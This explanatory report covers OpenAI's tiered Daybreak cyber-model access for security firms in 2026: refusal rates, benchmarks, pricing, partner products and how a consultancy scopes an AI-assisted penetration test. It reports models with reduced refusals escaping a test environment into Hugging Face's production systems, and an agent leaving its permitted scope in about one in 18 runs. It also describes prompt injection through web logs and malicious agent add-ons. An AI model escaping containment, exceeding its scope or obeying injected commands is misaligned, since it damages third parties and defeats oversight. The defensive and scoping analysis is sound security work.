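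Accenture, Capgemini and EY were on the June list of partners published by IT Brief. Accenture's cybersecurity head, Harpreet Sidhu, said in an August OpenAI post that the firm "will strengthen business resilience" by combining the models with its managed services. OpenAI also named Capgemini and EY in the post but didn't describe what either would do.

In early December, OpenAI showed 16 examples of members' work on its partner page, none of them from the nine consultancies it had named in August. The consultancies may also have begun work, but it would be harder to publicize than a product company's new feature because consultancies usually have to keep their clients' weaknesses confidential.

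## August 2026: two levels of access, Blue and Red

On 10 August 2026, OpenAI reorganized its access levels and allowed consultancies to use its strongest security model on clients' systems, subject to approval. In June, it had not made clear whether they could. Daybreak Blue replaced the level called "GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber", and Daybreak Red replaced the restricted access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Partners could request either level, and OpenAI described Red as the one for closely governed work such as red teaming and penetration testing.

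### What each level unlocks

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose flagship at the time, ran behind filters that screened security requests and sometimes blocked legitimate defensive work. Blue gives users the same model without those filters. The model's training is unchanged, so it still refuses some requests. OpenAI gave the example of penetration testing on production systems, the live systems a business depends on, which the model may refuse.

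Red avoids the trained refusals by supplying a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.6 Sol further to refuse fewer high-risk requests and do better at specialist tasks, such as finding unknown flaws and combining several into one attack.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Main model in August | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| What changes | Filters come off, trained refusals stay | The model itself refuses less and has specialist training |
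| Intended work | Finding vulnerabilities, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Vulnerability research, proving that weaknesses are exploitable, authorized attack testing |
| Largest input | 922,000 tokens | 272,000 tokens |

OpenAI is more cautious about the filters in its later troubleshooting guide, where it warns approved users that a filter may still block or slow a request, or send it to another model. Some safeguards can remain even under Red.

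For a consultancy, the two lists of intended work differ most on validation. According to an earlier OpenAI help page, the level that Blue replaced was meant for "vulnerability triaging and validation", but the current list for Blue mentions only triage, which means sorting weaknesses by urgency. SiliconANGLE also reported that Blue doesn't support working out whether a newly found weakness is exploitable. As described, Blue covers much of the work before and after an attack, but not the attack itself.

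The input limits listed on OpenAI's developer pages *Daybreak Blue* and *Daybreak Red* matter when a client hands over a large program. A tester with Red would have to give GPT-5.6-Cyber the code in smaller pieces or first use GPT-5.6 Sol to pick out the parts worth attacking.

### How often the models agreed to help

OpenAI compared the levels with an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits, getting past a login or turning limited access into administrator access.

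| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber under Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the answer rate by half a percentage point, or five more answers per thousand requests. Saebo and colleagues had left open what a model would do with the filters off. OpenAI's figures suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol would nearly always have refused requests this advanced anyway.

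A firm that sells attack testing therefore needs Red for the hardest parts of its work. With Blue alone, its testers would have to do almost all such tasks by hand or with another developer's model. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the best option available before August, refused more than four in ten of the requests, and OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had run into persistent refusals with it.

However, the test covers only advanced requests. It doesn't show how often Blue's users get help with reading code, analyzing malware or sorting a scanner's findings, which take up much of a consultant's time. It also measures only whether a model answers, so a model could score well by answering every request with attack code that doesn't run. OpenAI did not report how many requests the test contained, which makes it hard to tell whether the gap between 1.5% and 2.0% is meaningful.

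In one of OpenAI's published examples, the user asked for a program that gets around a computer's protection for stored passwords. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. The request didn't mention a client, a scope or a reason, so OpenAI has to rely on the checks it made before granting access and on monitoring afterwards.

### Where the specialist model did better and worse

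The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* argued that GPT-5.6-Cyber had changed mainly in compliance, not raw intelligence. OpenAI's capability tests mostly fit that view, since the specialist model did better on some and worse on others.

It beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue at judging new flaws. In that test, OpenAI gave each model the current version of an open-source program and asked for a technical write-up and proofs of concept with the greatest possible impact. The grade depended on how serious the findings were and how accurately the model rated their severity. Accurate ratings are useful to a consultancy because clients rely largely on them to decide what to fix first.

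GPT-5.6-Cyber costs more than GPT-5.6 Sol but did worse on a test of vulnerability discovery and report writing. In the test, an agent searches a codebase that contains a known flaw and earns points for serious findings, a working proof of concept and a good report. OpenAI thinks the specialist model lost points because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A tester can fix that fairly easily by writing the report or giving the findings to GPT-5.6 Sol to write up.

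ExploitBench produced the most surprising result. In this test, an agent must turn a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a full attack. More of the browser's defenses are switched on than in ExploitGym, and the agent gets less information. With the standard limit of 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue performed best and used its tokens more efficiently. When OpenAI doubled the limit to 600, the gap between the two models narrowed.

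The model that completed only 2.0% of advanced requests under Blue also performed best on a hard attack-writing exercise. OpenAI did not explain why the results differed. Perhaps the model treats an exercise on a known browser flaw as research, but not a request for a tool to use on someone's computer. The 2.0% figure doesn't show that Blue never helps with exploits. A consultancy would learn more by trying a sample of its own routine requests at both levels.

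OpenAI's own results show that GPT-5.6-Cyber did not outperform the company's other models at every task, although Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* stated that it did. Comparing scores from different months can also mislead. OpenAI reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym in June, while Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives 32.1% for the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber. The likely reason is that OpenAI had moved to a new version of the test by August. The newer model scored higher on that version.

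### What the models cost

OpenAI charges $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber*. Customers can also reach both levels through Amazon Bedrock, a service for using AI models inside an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, but they must still enroll in Daybreak first, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). In August, AWS's *Daybreak Red* listed GPT-5.6-Cyber at $13.75 for input and $82.50 for output, 10% above OpenAI's price.

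On 21 August, soon after the launch, OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Blue, by 20% to $4 and its output price by a third to $20. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a promotional price that would last at least until 21 November. AWS had not changed its listed price for GPT-5.6-Cyber as of 25 August.

Suppose an agent reads 10 million tokens during a job and writes 1 million.

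| Model and seller | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | $40 | $20 | $60 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, from OpenAI | $125 | $75 | $200 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Bedrock | $137.50 | $82.50 | $220 |

Real bills would differ. An agent resends much of the same material to the model at every step, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for material it has stored from an earlier step. But GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would probably use more tokens on the same job. A difference of about $140 matters little in a test that takes a skilled person a week or two, but it matters more to a provider that constantly scans hundreds of clients' systems. This is one reason to keep routine work on Blue.

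Location could be a bigger obstacle than price for some clients. In August, AWS ran GPT-5.6-Cyber only in its Ohio region. A European bank that requires its data to stay in Europe could not have let a consultancy use the model through AWS.

### Conditions of access

OpenAI controls access to both levels through identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and formal legal statements by the applicant. An organization first submits an intake form. Persona then verifies the business, and OpenAI runs its own checks before deciding whether to grant Blue, Red or both. A commercial contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

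After approval, nothing changes until an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular employees or projects. With newer models, the user may also have to turn it on for each request. A consultancy can therefore limit Red to staff who do attack testing, and those testers can use the ordinary safeguards for their other work.

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red by exception. They need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device used to log in, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to get into the account. OpenAI first set 1 September as the date for this rule but later gave existing users until 1 October. The rule doesn't automatically cover a consultancy's employees, because organizations have separate security requirements.

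OpenAI found a technical error in its identity verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologized and asked the users to apply again.

Ordinary approval still leaves independent consultants in an unclear position, unlike members of the partner network. According to the overview on its help site, OpenAI accepts authorized tests of other people's systems but restricts Daybreak to internal use, and it refers companies with customer-facing work to the partner program. A consultant with a client's written permission seems to meet the authorization requirement but may break the internal-use rule.

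OpenAI lists defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight as safeguards that member firms' client engagements can include, "depending on the work". It expects the firm and the client to agree on the boundaries of the job and to review the findings before anyone acts on them. It does not specify which safeguards are required for which kind of test.

In *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, Ticong (2026) suggested that service providers' contracts should name the systems they may test and the people who can authorize advanced actions, and that providers should keep enough records to reconstruct what the model did. She warned companies without attack specialists against treating Red as a shortcut into penetration testing. An inexperienced operator cannot rely on a model that agrees to 95% of advanced requests to identify the unwise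 ones.

### Keeping an agent within its scope

OpenAI also published safety advice for users of the models. It advised them to keep agents in an isolated environment, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to test that isolation regularly. It also advised them to specify which systems and actions are authorized and to set the agent's permissions to match. OpenAI "strongly" encouraged users of Codex, its programming agent, to turn on a mode that reviews actions needing extra permissions and can block destructive ones.

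In the July break-in at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running with reduced refusals, escaped from an OpenAI test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems while looking for solutions to ExploitGym tasks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. A consultancy runs similar models, also with reduced refusals, near its clients' live systems, where a stray agent could damage a client's business or attack a company that never agreed to a test.

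GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved in that break-in, but OpenAI later tested whether models would attack a service outside the permitted scope. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went outside that scope in 5.51% of the graded runs, or about one in 18, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. A careful firm would give the model such instructions, so the rate in real work may be lower. Even a much lower rate would be serious for a firm that runs hundreds of tests a year.

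The advice on isolation is difficult to follow in a penetration test, because the target is often a production system on the open internet. One compromise would be to run the agent on a machine that can connect only to addresses within the test's scope, and to have a person approve risky steps. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio made a similar point to Infosecurity Magazine, welcoming OpenAI's guidance but saying that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". Illumio has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for dividing networks into zones, but a network rule does block a connection whether or not the model follows its instructions.

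### The complaint about Blue

Some security researchers complained that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The Vanguard USA reported this in November, citing TechCrunch.

Goller had been more positive in August, when he said Blue fixed the gap that had left Hugging Face's responders unable to use leading models during their emergency. The two opinions are compatible because they concern different work. Blue's intended uses include malware analysis and incident response, but a researcher who has to prove that a new flaw is dangerous needs the kind of help that GPT-5.6 Sol mostly refused in OpenAI's test.

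The complaint was stronger by late November than it would have been at the launch. In August, Blue loosened the safeguards on OpenAI's flagship model. By 30 November, OpenAI had released several newer general-purpose models, and most of them kept their standard safeguards under Blue.

| General-purpose models | Under Blue | Under Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
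| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, with an exception for organizations that also have Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |

A defender with only Blue had to choose between a newer model with full safeguards and an older one with fewer. In a November test of building attacks on known flaws in server software, GPT-6 Astra under Blue refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber, the new specialist model, completed 95%, according to kv.by's Russian-language article *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*.

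The closest OpenAI came to a reply was in late November, when it wrote on its help site that it was working on bringing reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers and suggested GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna in the meantime. By the end of the month, Blue users could get reduced refusals on Astra if their organization was also approved for Red. That helps a consultancy that gives Red to its attack testers and Blue to everyone else, but not independent researchers, who can't apply for Red.

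OpenAI's earlier argument for broad access may explain the delay. In its safety assessment of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reasoned that defenders would benefit because the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so it aimed its safeguards at large-scale misuse. That argument gets weaker as models get better at attacking. OpenAI had postponed Astra's release in August because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that these abilities had reached "Critical", the level above "High". GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated only High, so OpenAI was willing to give vetted organizations a specialist attack model while it held back a stronger general-purpose one.

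How much Blue's limits disadvantage defenders depends on how close the open models come to OpenAI's best on real attacks, and the published account of the complaint includes no such comparison. Loosening Astra for every Blue user would also loosen it for individuals whom OpenAI knows mainly through an identity check and a hardware key. A consultancy in the partner program can avoid most of the problem by qualifying for Red, but a researcher working alone has to use Blue or the same open models as the attackers.

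## September 2026: the network gets its name and its products

OpenAI renamed the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program the Daybreak Defense Network between 10 August and 3 September 2026. Its partner page still used the old name on 10 August. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, used the new one without mentioning a change. Sophos, a British security vendor that had joined in June, confirmed in a product announcement that both names refer to the same program.

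OpenAI left most of the partner page as it was but replaced 20 quotations from partners with 16 short descriptions of what members do with the models. In one of the August quotations, an Akamai executive was "excited to evaluate" how the company might use GPT-5.5. The later descriptions are more specific, although some of the products were unfinished.

### What the September figures count

OpenAI said members were announcing more than 35 products and partner-operated services that use the Daybreak models, but its post did not list them. The total probably includes unfinished products. Sophos announced its tool while still developing it, and Cloudflare offered its service only to customers it invited.

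OpenAI also reported that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak. Most of these use the models rather than sell them. The number of separate companies may be lower than 2,000, since one company can have several workspaces. OpenAI did not say how many had Blue and how many had Red.

The largest amount, $1 billion, is for subsidized access, training and support for defenders with few resources. OpenAI gave priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) described the money as credit for OpenAI's own products, so the commitment probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion. Organizations apply through a separate form, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access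 credits*. The form states that applying does not guarantee "partner services", which suggests that members may provide some of the help, but OpenAI has not explained how.

OpenAI wanted recipients to use the $1 billion within six months. At OpenAI's list prices, that would pay for five million $200 jobs with GPT-5.6-Cyber, or more than 27,000 a day. A water utility with one or two security staff could not review much of that output, so a lack of trained people may limit the effect more than a lack of credit.

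OpenAI acknowledged that access is useful only to people who know how to use it. It started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of US public bodies with security, to train a first group of public sector and water system defenders. Help Net Security noted that OpenAI had not given the group's size. Earlier, after attacks on US water systems, OpenAI had offered up to $1 million in credits and help. According to OpenAI, the teams that used this support developed patches and confirmed the fixes while the water kept running, but OpenAI did not report how many flaws they fixed.

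### What members get and how they join

Members get access to the models and work with OpenAI's technical staff to design and test new defensive workflows. They can then sell the results as a product integration or a managed service. This right to sell is the main difference from ordinary Daybreak approval, which covers only internal work.

Joining takes four steps. A company first fills in OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner* form, describing the customers' need, the proposed use and what it hopes to build. If the proposal looks like a good fit, OpenAI contacts the company to discuss it. The company then builds and validates its product or service with help from OpenAI's cyber deployment engineers, which includes work on safeguards. Finally, the company launches it. Applying still does not guarantee admission or access to a model.

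OpenAI publishes usage prices for its models but has not said whether members pay a fee. On the form, OpenAI invites companies to "co-sell" with it, which usually means pursuing customers together, but it has not disclosed how they would divide the revenue.

The network's admission criteria are not public. For ordinary Daybreak access, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. It may judge prospective network members similarly. There is also no full public list of members with joining dates. OpenAI shows members as a grid of logos, so the dates have to come from the companies' own announcements.

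### Deciding what to fix first

Several of the products help customers decide which flaws to repair when they can't repair them all. In *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues describe a scanner that has just reported 4,000 vulnerabilities, 78 of them critical. The scanner can't tell whether the faulty code is in use, but Cloudflare often can because its customers' web traffic passes through its network. It can see which parts of a website are busy and which attackers have been probing.

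Cloudflare's service starts with a snapshot of this traffic and of the site's existing protections. One AI agent works out which code handles which web requests, and other agents search that code for flaws. They can look harder at code behind a busy or recently attacked page, but they must find evidence of a flaw in the code itself before reporting it. The service then rates each flaw's risk and can raise the rating if the page is busy or under attack.

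GPT-5.6-Cyber does much of this work on OpenAI's servers, so parts of the customer's code leave Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare first removes material that isn't needed for the investigation. It also treats the code and logs as evidence, not as instructions. Otherwise, an attacker could hide a command in a web request, and the model might follow it when reading the logs.

The customer receives a proposed patch for each flaw. Where the evidence supports it, Cloudflare also proposes a rule for its web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach the site. The rule can protect the site while developers review the patch. In one example, a flaw let an attacker get around a restriction by overriding the HTTP method, which specifies whether a web request is meant to fetch, change or delete something. Cloudflare wrote a rule that applied only to requests that could reach the faulty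 code.

A rule that is too broad would block the site's legitimate visitors, so Cloudflare proposes one only when it can connect the flaw to a specific enough web address. It tests each rule on artificial requests, and its staff check the results before the customer sees them. The artificial requests may not include every unusual thing that real visitors do, so a rule could pass the test and still block legitimate visitors.

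It is less clear who decides to switch a rule on. Sanderson and colleagues wrote that customers decide whether to make any change, but also that Cloudflare will deploy rules if the customer has authorized it to defend the site. Both can be true if the customer gives permission in advance, but then a rule could take effect before anyone at the customer's company has looked at it.

Sophos planned to answer the same question using information from inside the customer's network. Its tool, Exploit Path Verification, would analyze missing patches, security settings, network connections, user permissions and known attacks, then give one of four verdicts. The examples here use an invented server that lacks an important patch.

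| Verdict | What Sophos might find |
|---|---|
| Confirmed Exploitable | An attacker can reach the server, and nothing stops a known attack |
| Blocked by a Control | An attacker can reach the server, but its security software stops the attack |
| Not Reachable | The network gives an attacker no route to the server |
| Insufficient Evidence | Sophos can't tell how the server is connected |

A customer could rely too heavily on "Blocked by a Control" because security software may recognize a well-known version of an attack but miss a slightly altered one. Sophos intended the tool to check whether a protection stops a whole technique or only a common public proof of concept, and to find minor flaws that together form an attack path.

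"Confirmed Exploitable" also appears to mean less than it would in a penetration test, because Sophos said the tool reasons from evidence about the network and did not mention running the attack. Customers would see the evidence, and Sophos's analysts would review the verdicts. Sophos announced the tool without a release date. By early December, OpenAI was describing it on the partner page as something Sophos already used, but it is unclear whether customers could buy it.

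### Running the attack and planning the repair

On 12 August, two days after OpenAI let partners request Red, Palo Alto Networks announced in *Putting OpenAI Cyber Models to Work for Defenders* (2026) that its Unit 42 experts would use OpenAI's latest cyber models in customers' environments. The models search for vulnerabilities, wrong settings, leaked passwords and unmanaged systems. Unit 42 then simulates an attack to see which weaknesses an intruder could exploit and how far the intruder could get. The customer receives a repair plan that starts with the fixes that would block the most important attack paths.

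Palo Alto Networks reported that 36% of the exposures it found in its early work matched no entry in CVE, the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. These were not necessarily new software flaws, because the catalog doesn't cover problems specific to one company, such as a leaked password or a wrong setting. Even a perfect scanner for known vulnerabilities would miss those problems. The company did not say how many exposures it found, how many customers were involved, or how many of the exposures OpenAI's models had found.

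Unit 42 uses models from several developers and gives each task to the one it considers best suited. The company's research found that different models miss different vulnerabilities. Unit 42's customers are therefore less exposed to the vulnerabilities a single model misses than customers of a provider that uses only OpenAI's models.

HackerOne, whose platform connects organizations with independent security researchers, concentrates more on repairs. On 3 September, HackerOne (2026) made GPT cyber models available in three of its products, and customers can choose whether to turn them on. The products can use the models to find and check flaws and to trace each one to its root cause. Tracing the cause could save developers a lot of work if, for example, ten reports all come from one mistake in shared code.

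Developers then receive a plan for the fix. HackerOne designed the plans to shorten repairs but gave no figures. A good plan reduces the time spent working out what to change, but the company must still approve the change and find a safe time to install it. Delays in those steps may partly explain why the slowest teams in the Cyentia Institute's report took so long to fix serious flaws.

Some members are using the models to protect other AI systems. AI agents often rely on add-ons such as skills, which are packaged instructions, and MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. A malicious add-on could cause an agent to send a company's files to an attacker. Tenable uses GPT cyber models and its own researchers to inspect these add-ons before a customer installs them. Cisco has a similar scanner, but OpenAI said in early December that Cisco was still validating Blue and Red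 for it.

*OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) advises buyers to ask what data a tool can reach, where a person must approve its actions, and how someone will independently verify the findings and fixes. Cloudflare's description largely answers the first two questions. Cloudflare's own staff check the findings and fixes, so a customer that wants independent verification would have to arrange it.

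### Who gets to sell the strongest models

The Stack, a technology news site, argued in August that AI developers were creating a "segregated market" for security tools. Chosen vendors could sell features built on the most powerful models, while most of their customers probably couldn't get those models themselves. Its example was Palo Alto Networks' use of GPT-5.6-Cyber. A vendor that OpenAI rejects can't offer the same features and, without published criteria, may not know what to change before reapplying.

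The disadvantage is smaller if a rejected vendor can use another developer's model, as some members already do. According to HackerOne's *Advanced Cyber AI Changed the Threat Model*, some of the company's products offer Anthropic's Claude Mythos as well as GPT cyber models. But Anthropic has also been selective about who gets Mythos, so both developers could turn down a small vendor.

All 16 examples on the partner page come from companies that sell security products. The closest to a consultancy is Unit 42, which SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks to run OpenAI cyber models inside customer networks* (2026) calls a consulting arm. SentinelOne's Wayfinder is a similar service, whose experts use the models to study risky code, malware and signs of a break-in. TrustedSec, an independent consultancy that joined on 8 October, was not among the examples in early December. That is only weak evidence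 about whether it was using the models, since OpenAI also left out Akamai and Fortinet, two vendors it had named as partners in August.

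## October 2026: TrustedSec joins, and how a model-assisted test runs

TrustedSec, a consultancy in Fairlawn, Ohio, announced on 8 October 2026 that it had joined the Daybreak Defense Network. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the National Security Agency and the Marine Corps, founded the firm in 2012. It simulates attacks and investigates break-ins for large companies and governments, and it trains the US military's Cyber Protection Teams.

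TrustedSec planned for its consultants to use the models across their client work, whereas NCC Group had started with internal research and SpecterOps with problems related to its own product. TrustedSec's consultants would use Daybreak Blue for defensive analysis and security assessments, and Daybreak Red for authorized research and attack testing.

| Service | What the model would do | What the consultants would do |
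|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Work out how separate weaknesses could form an attack path to a critical system | Check the path against the client's real environment, test the defenses and suggest changes |
| Penetration tests, application and cloud assessments | Help review code, and analyze settings, permissions and trust relationships | Validate each finding, judge its effect on the business and advise on the fix |
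| Purple teaming | Analyze the records of an exercise, find gaps in monitoring and help improve detection | Test the improvements together with the client's team |
| Threat hunting and incident response | Organize evidence, connect related activity and suggest leads | Judge each lead against the evidence |

A trust relationship means that one system accepts users or programs that another system has already approved.

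TrustedSec wrote that it wanted to determine which weaknesses matter, not just find more of them. To judge a weakness, a consultant needs to know whether an attacker can reach it, which permissions the attack requires, what protections are in place and which business operations the attack would disrupt. A model can get some of this information from code and settings, but the rest often has to come from the client's employees.

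In the announcement, TrustedSec described only plans and reported no completed client work with the models. It said it would use Blue and Red "where approved", so it may not have had both levels at the time. It promised to evaluate each workflow before using it more widely, but didn't say what a workflow would need to achieve to pass. Its plans for incident response were the most tentative, because it intended only to "explore" that use.

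### What TrustedSec has published since

The closest thing to a follow-up is TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, which its chief technology officer, Justin Elze, wrote on 19 November. It is about software that lets a language model run an attack, and it contains no client results from the Daybreak models. The model picks an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Attackers have already used such software in real break-ins.

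Elze argues that this makes it easy to study a single target at length. Attackers used to prefer flaws in widely used products because one exploit could work against thousands of targets. Studying one company's old or custom-built application took hours and brought a smaller return, so many of these applications have never been thoroughly tested. "Limited attacker attention was never a control," he wrote. If he is right, a consultancy could also get the most from a model by using it to test these applications.

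He was cautious about the results, however. "Runtime is not coverage," he wrote, and an agent could work all night without testing whether a junior employee can approve a manager's expenses. Repeated attempts help only if the model uses the responses to correct its guesses, and a model can use many tokens on a false alarm. The operator still has to decide which questions are in scope and how much evidence is enough.

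TrustedSec had used AI in its tests before it joined the network. In a September podcast, *The Agent Will Handle It*, Elze and Walton (2026) discussed using models to cover more ground, research vulnerabilities and write payloads, the code that an attack delivers to its target. To show what the Daybreak models added, TrustedSec will have to compare any results it publishes with those of its earlier tools.

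On some jobs, its consultants may not be able to use the models at all. *LLMHaxor Update* (Walton, 2026) describes clients who make testers work from a machine the client provides. Without internet access, or under strict disclosure rules, the tester may have to do without cloud-based AI tools. For these situations, Walton maintains a small program that works with a model running on the machine itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber runs on OpenAI or AWS servers, so it would be unavailable unless the client relaxed its rules.

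### What the client has to agree to

Suppose a company called Larkfield runs online booking for 300 dental clinics. Patients and receptionists use its website, and a cloud account stores the patients' X-rays and medical forms. Larkfield hires a member of the network to test both, and gives the testers its source code. This hypothetical test follows the practices that TrustedSec and several industry bodies recommend.

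Larkfield first has to decide whether it wants AI in the test. TrustedSec promised to use the models only with client authorization, which most testing firms seem to think is necessary. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by CREST, which accredits security testing companies. The survey covered 26 providers of threat-led penetration tests, which imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular organization. Of these providers, 92% said that sending client information to an outside AI service requires explicit approval, and 62% said the same of autonomous testing. The survey asked which uses most clearly need approval, so the other 38% would not necessarily let an agent act without asking.

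Larkfield may have to pay more if it refuses AI tools. Kucinic explains in *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?* that clients of Packetlabs, a Canadian testing company, can ask for a test without them. Packetlabs then plans the job again and quotes a new price.

If Larkfield says yes, the consultancy will send Larkfield's code and a list of its cloud permissions to OpenAI or AWS. Daybreak approval does not include Zero Data Retention, a separate arrangement under which OpenAI keeps neither the requests nor the model's answers after processing them. Larkfield should therefore ask what OpenAI will keep, for how long and in which country. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system designed to detect suspicious patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. The system could ease the conflict between monitoring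 and confidentiality if OpenAI allows it for the cyber models.

Packetlabs processes data only in the region the client has approved, and it skips the AI step if no suitable service is available there.

Larkfield also needs to know whether anyone may train a model on its data. OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in, but its customer in this test is the consultancy, which could opt in without asking Larkfield. The contract should forbid that. It should also state whether the consultancy may use the code and findings to improve its own tools, since OpenAI's policy doesn't cover the consultancy's own copies.

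The hardest question may be who pays for any damage. Larkfield would probably have no contract with OpenAI, because OpenAI gives access to the member, not to the member's customers. If an agent deleted a week of appointments, Larkfield would have to claim against the consultancy. Guidance published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls for both the service contract and the insurance to explicitly cover an AI's autonomous actions. A consultancy whose policy excludes them could face a loss far larger than its fee.

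The consultancy could also owe money to OpenAI if its contract has the same liability clause as the standard Trusted Access contract. For example, if the agent strayed onto the system of a payment company that had never agreed to a test, the consultancy might face claims from both Larkfield and the payment company and have to reimburse OpenAI. Some testing contracts reduce the possible damage by requiring the client to make backups beforehand.

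Finally, the two sides should agree on what the report will disclose about AI. Larkfield would benefit from knowing which parts of the system the model examined, which steps a safeguard blocked and who checked each finding. For example, if a safeguard stopped the model from testing the login page, the model's results can't show that the page is safe. Larkfield would learn very little if the report said only that the consultancy used AI.

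### The industry's rules for testers who use AI

Larkfield can take some of these terms from CREST's nine principles for AI. CREST expects firms to tell clients how they use AI, whether the data may train models, and whether it may leave agreed jurisdictions. It also expects firms to keep records that others can review and, where practical, to arrange a fallback in case the AI service fails.

CREST began checking some of this in July 2026. One set of rules, part of its general requirements for accredited companies, covers any AI use that could affect a client. Kucinic notes that this includes even using AI to summarize client information. A second, optional set covers penetration testing. It requires qualified testers to decide whether each finding is real and how severe it is, keeps the AI within the approved scope, and excludes fully autonomous attacks.

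In CREST's announcement of the accreditation, Simpson (2026) wrote that more than 50 members had already started the process. In *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Infosecurity Magazine that CREST could enforce the rules through its complaints and discipline procedures. Clients can therefore complain to CREST as well as go to court.

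In September, Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* listed the first ten accredited companies. They included Packetlabs but not TrustedSec, NCC Group or SpecterOps. The accreditation was new and voluntary, so a firm's absence from the list doesn't mean it handles AI badly. But Larkfield could not treat membership in OpenAI's network as a substitute for accreditation, because OpenAI has not published its admission criteria.

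*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), from the PCI Security Standards Council, is narrower. It covers assessments of whether a company meets the payment card industry's security standards, not penetration tests as such. It treats AI as a tool that cannot act as the assessor, and it requires a qualified person to stay actively involved. If Larkfield takes card payments and later shows its test report to a PCI assessor, the assessor still has to judge the evidence.

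### Turning the scope into technical limits

A human tester can use common sense where a scope is vague, but an agent might not, so the consultancy turns as much of the scope as possible into limits that software enforces. Larkfield also builds a copy of its website with made-up patients, which keeps real medical forms away from the model and protects real appointments from the test.

| What Larkfield agreed to | What the consultancy sets up |
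|---|---|
| Test only the website copy and one cloud account | The agent's machine can connect only to those two systems and the AI service |
| Don't change anything in the cloud account | The agent's login can read settings but can't alter them |
| Don't overload the website | The software limits the number of requests per second |
| Ask before trying an attack that changes data | The agent waits until a consultant approves the step |
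| Either side may stop the test | One switch ends the agent's connections and cancels its logins |

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has developed a standard for autonomous testing platforms. It has 173 requirements, 26 of them about staying within the test's scope. The standard is meant for systems with more freedom than Larkfield's agent has, but some of the problems are the same.

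For example, OWASP requires platforms to recognize private network addresses. Thousands of companies use the same private addresses inside their networks, so an approved address can lead to the wrong company's machine if the agent connects to the wrong network. Platforms must also check permissions that cover every web address under a domain name. Larkfield might approve all addresses ending in its name and forget that another company runs its help pages.

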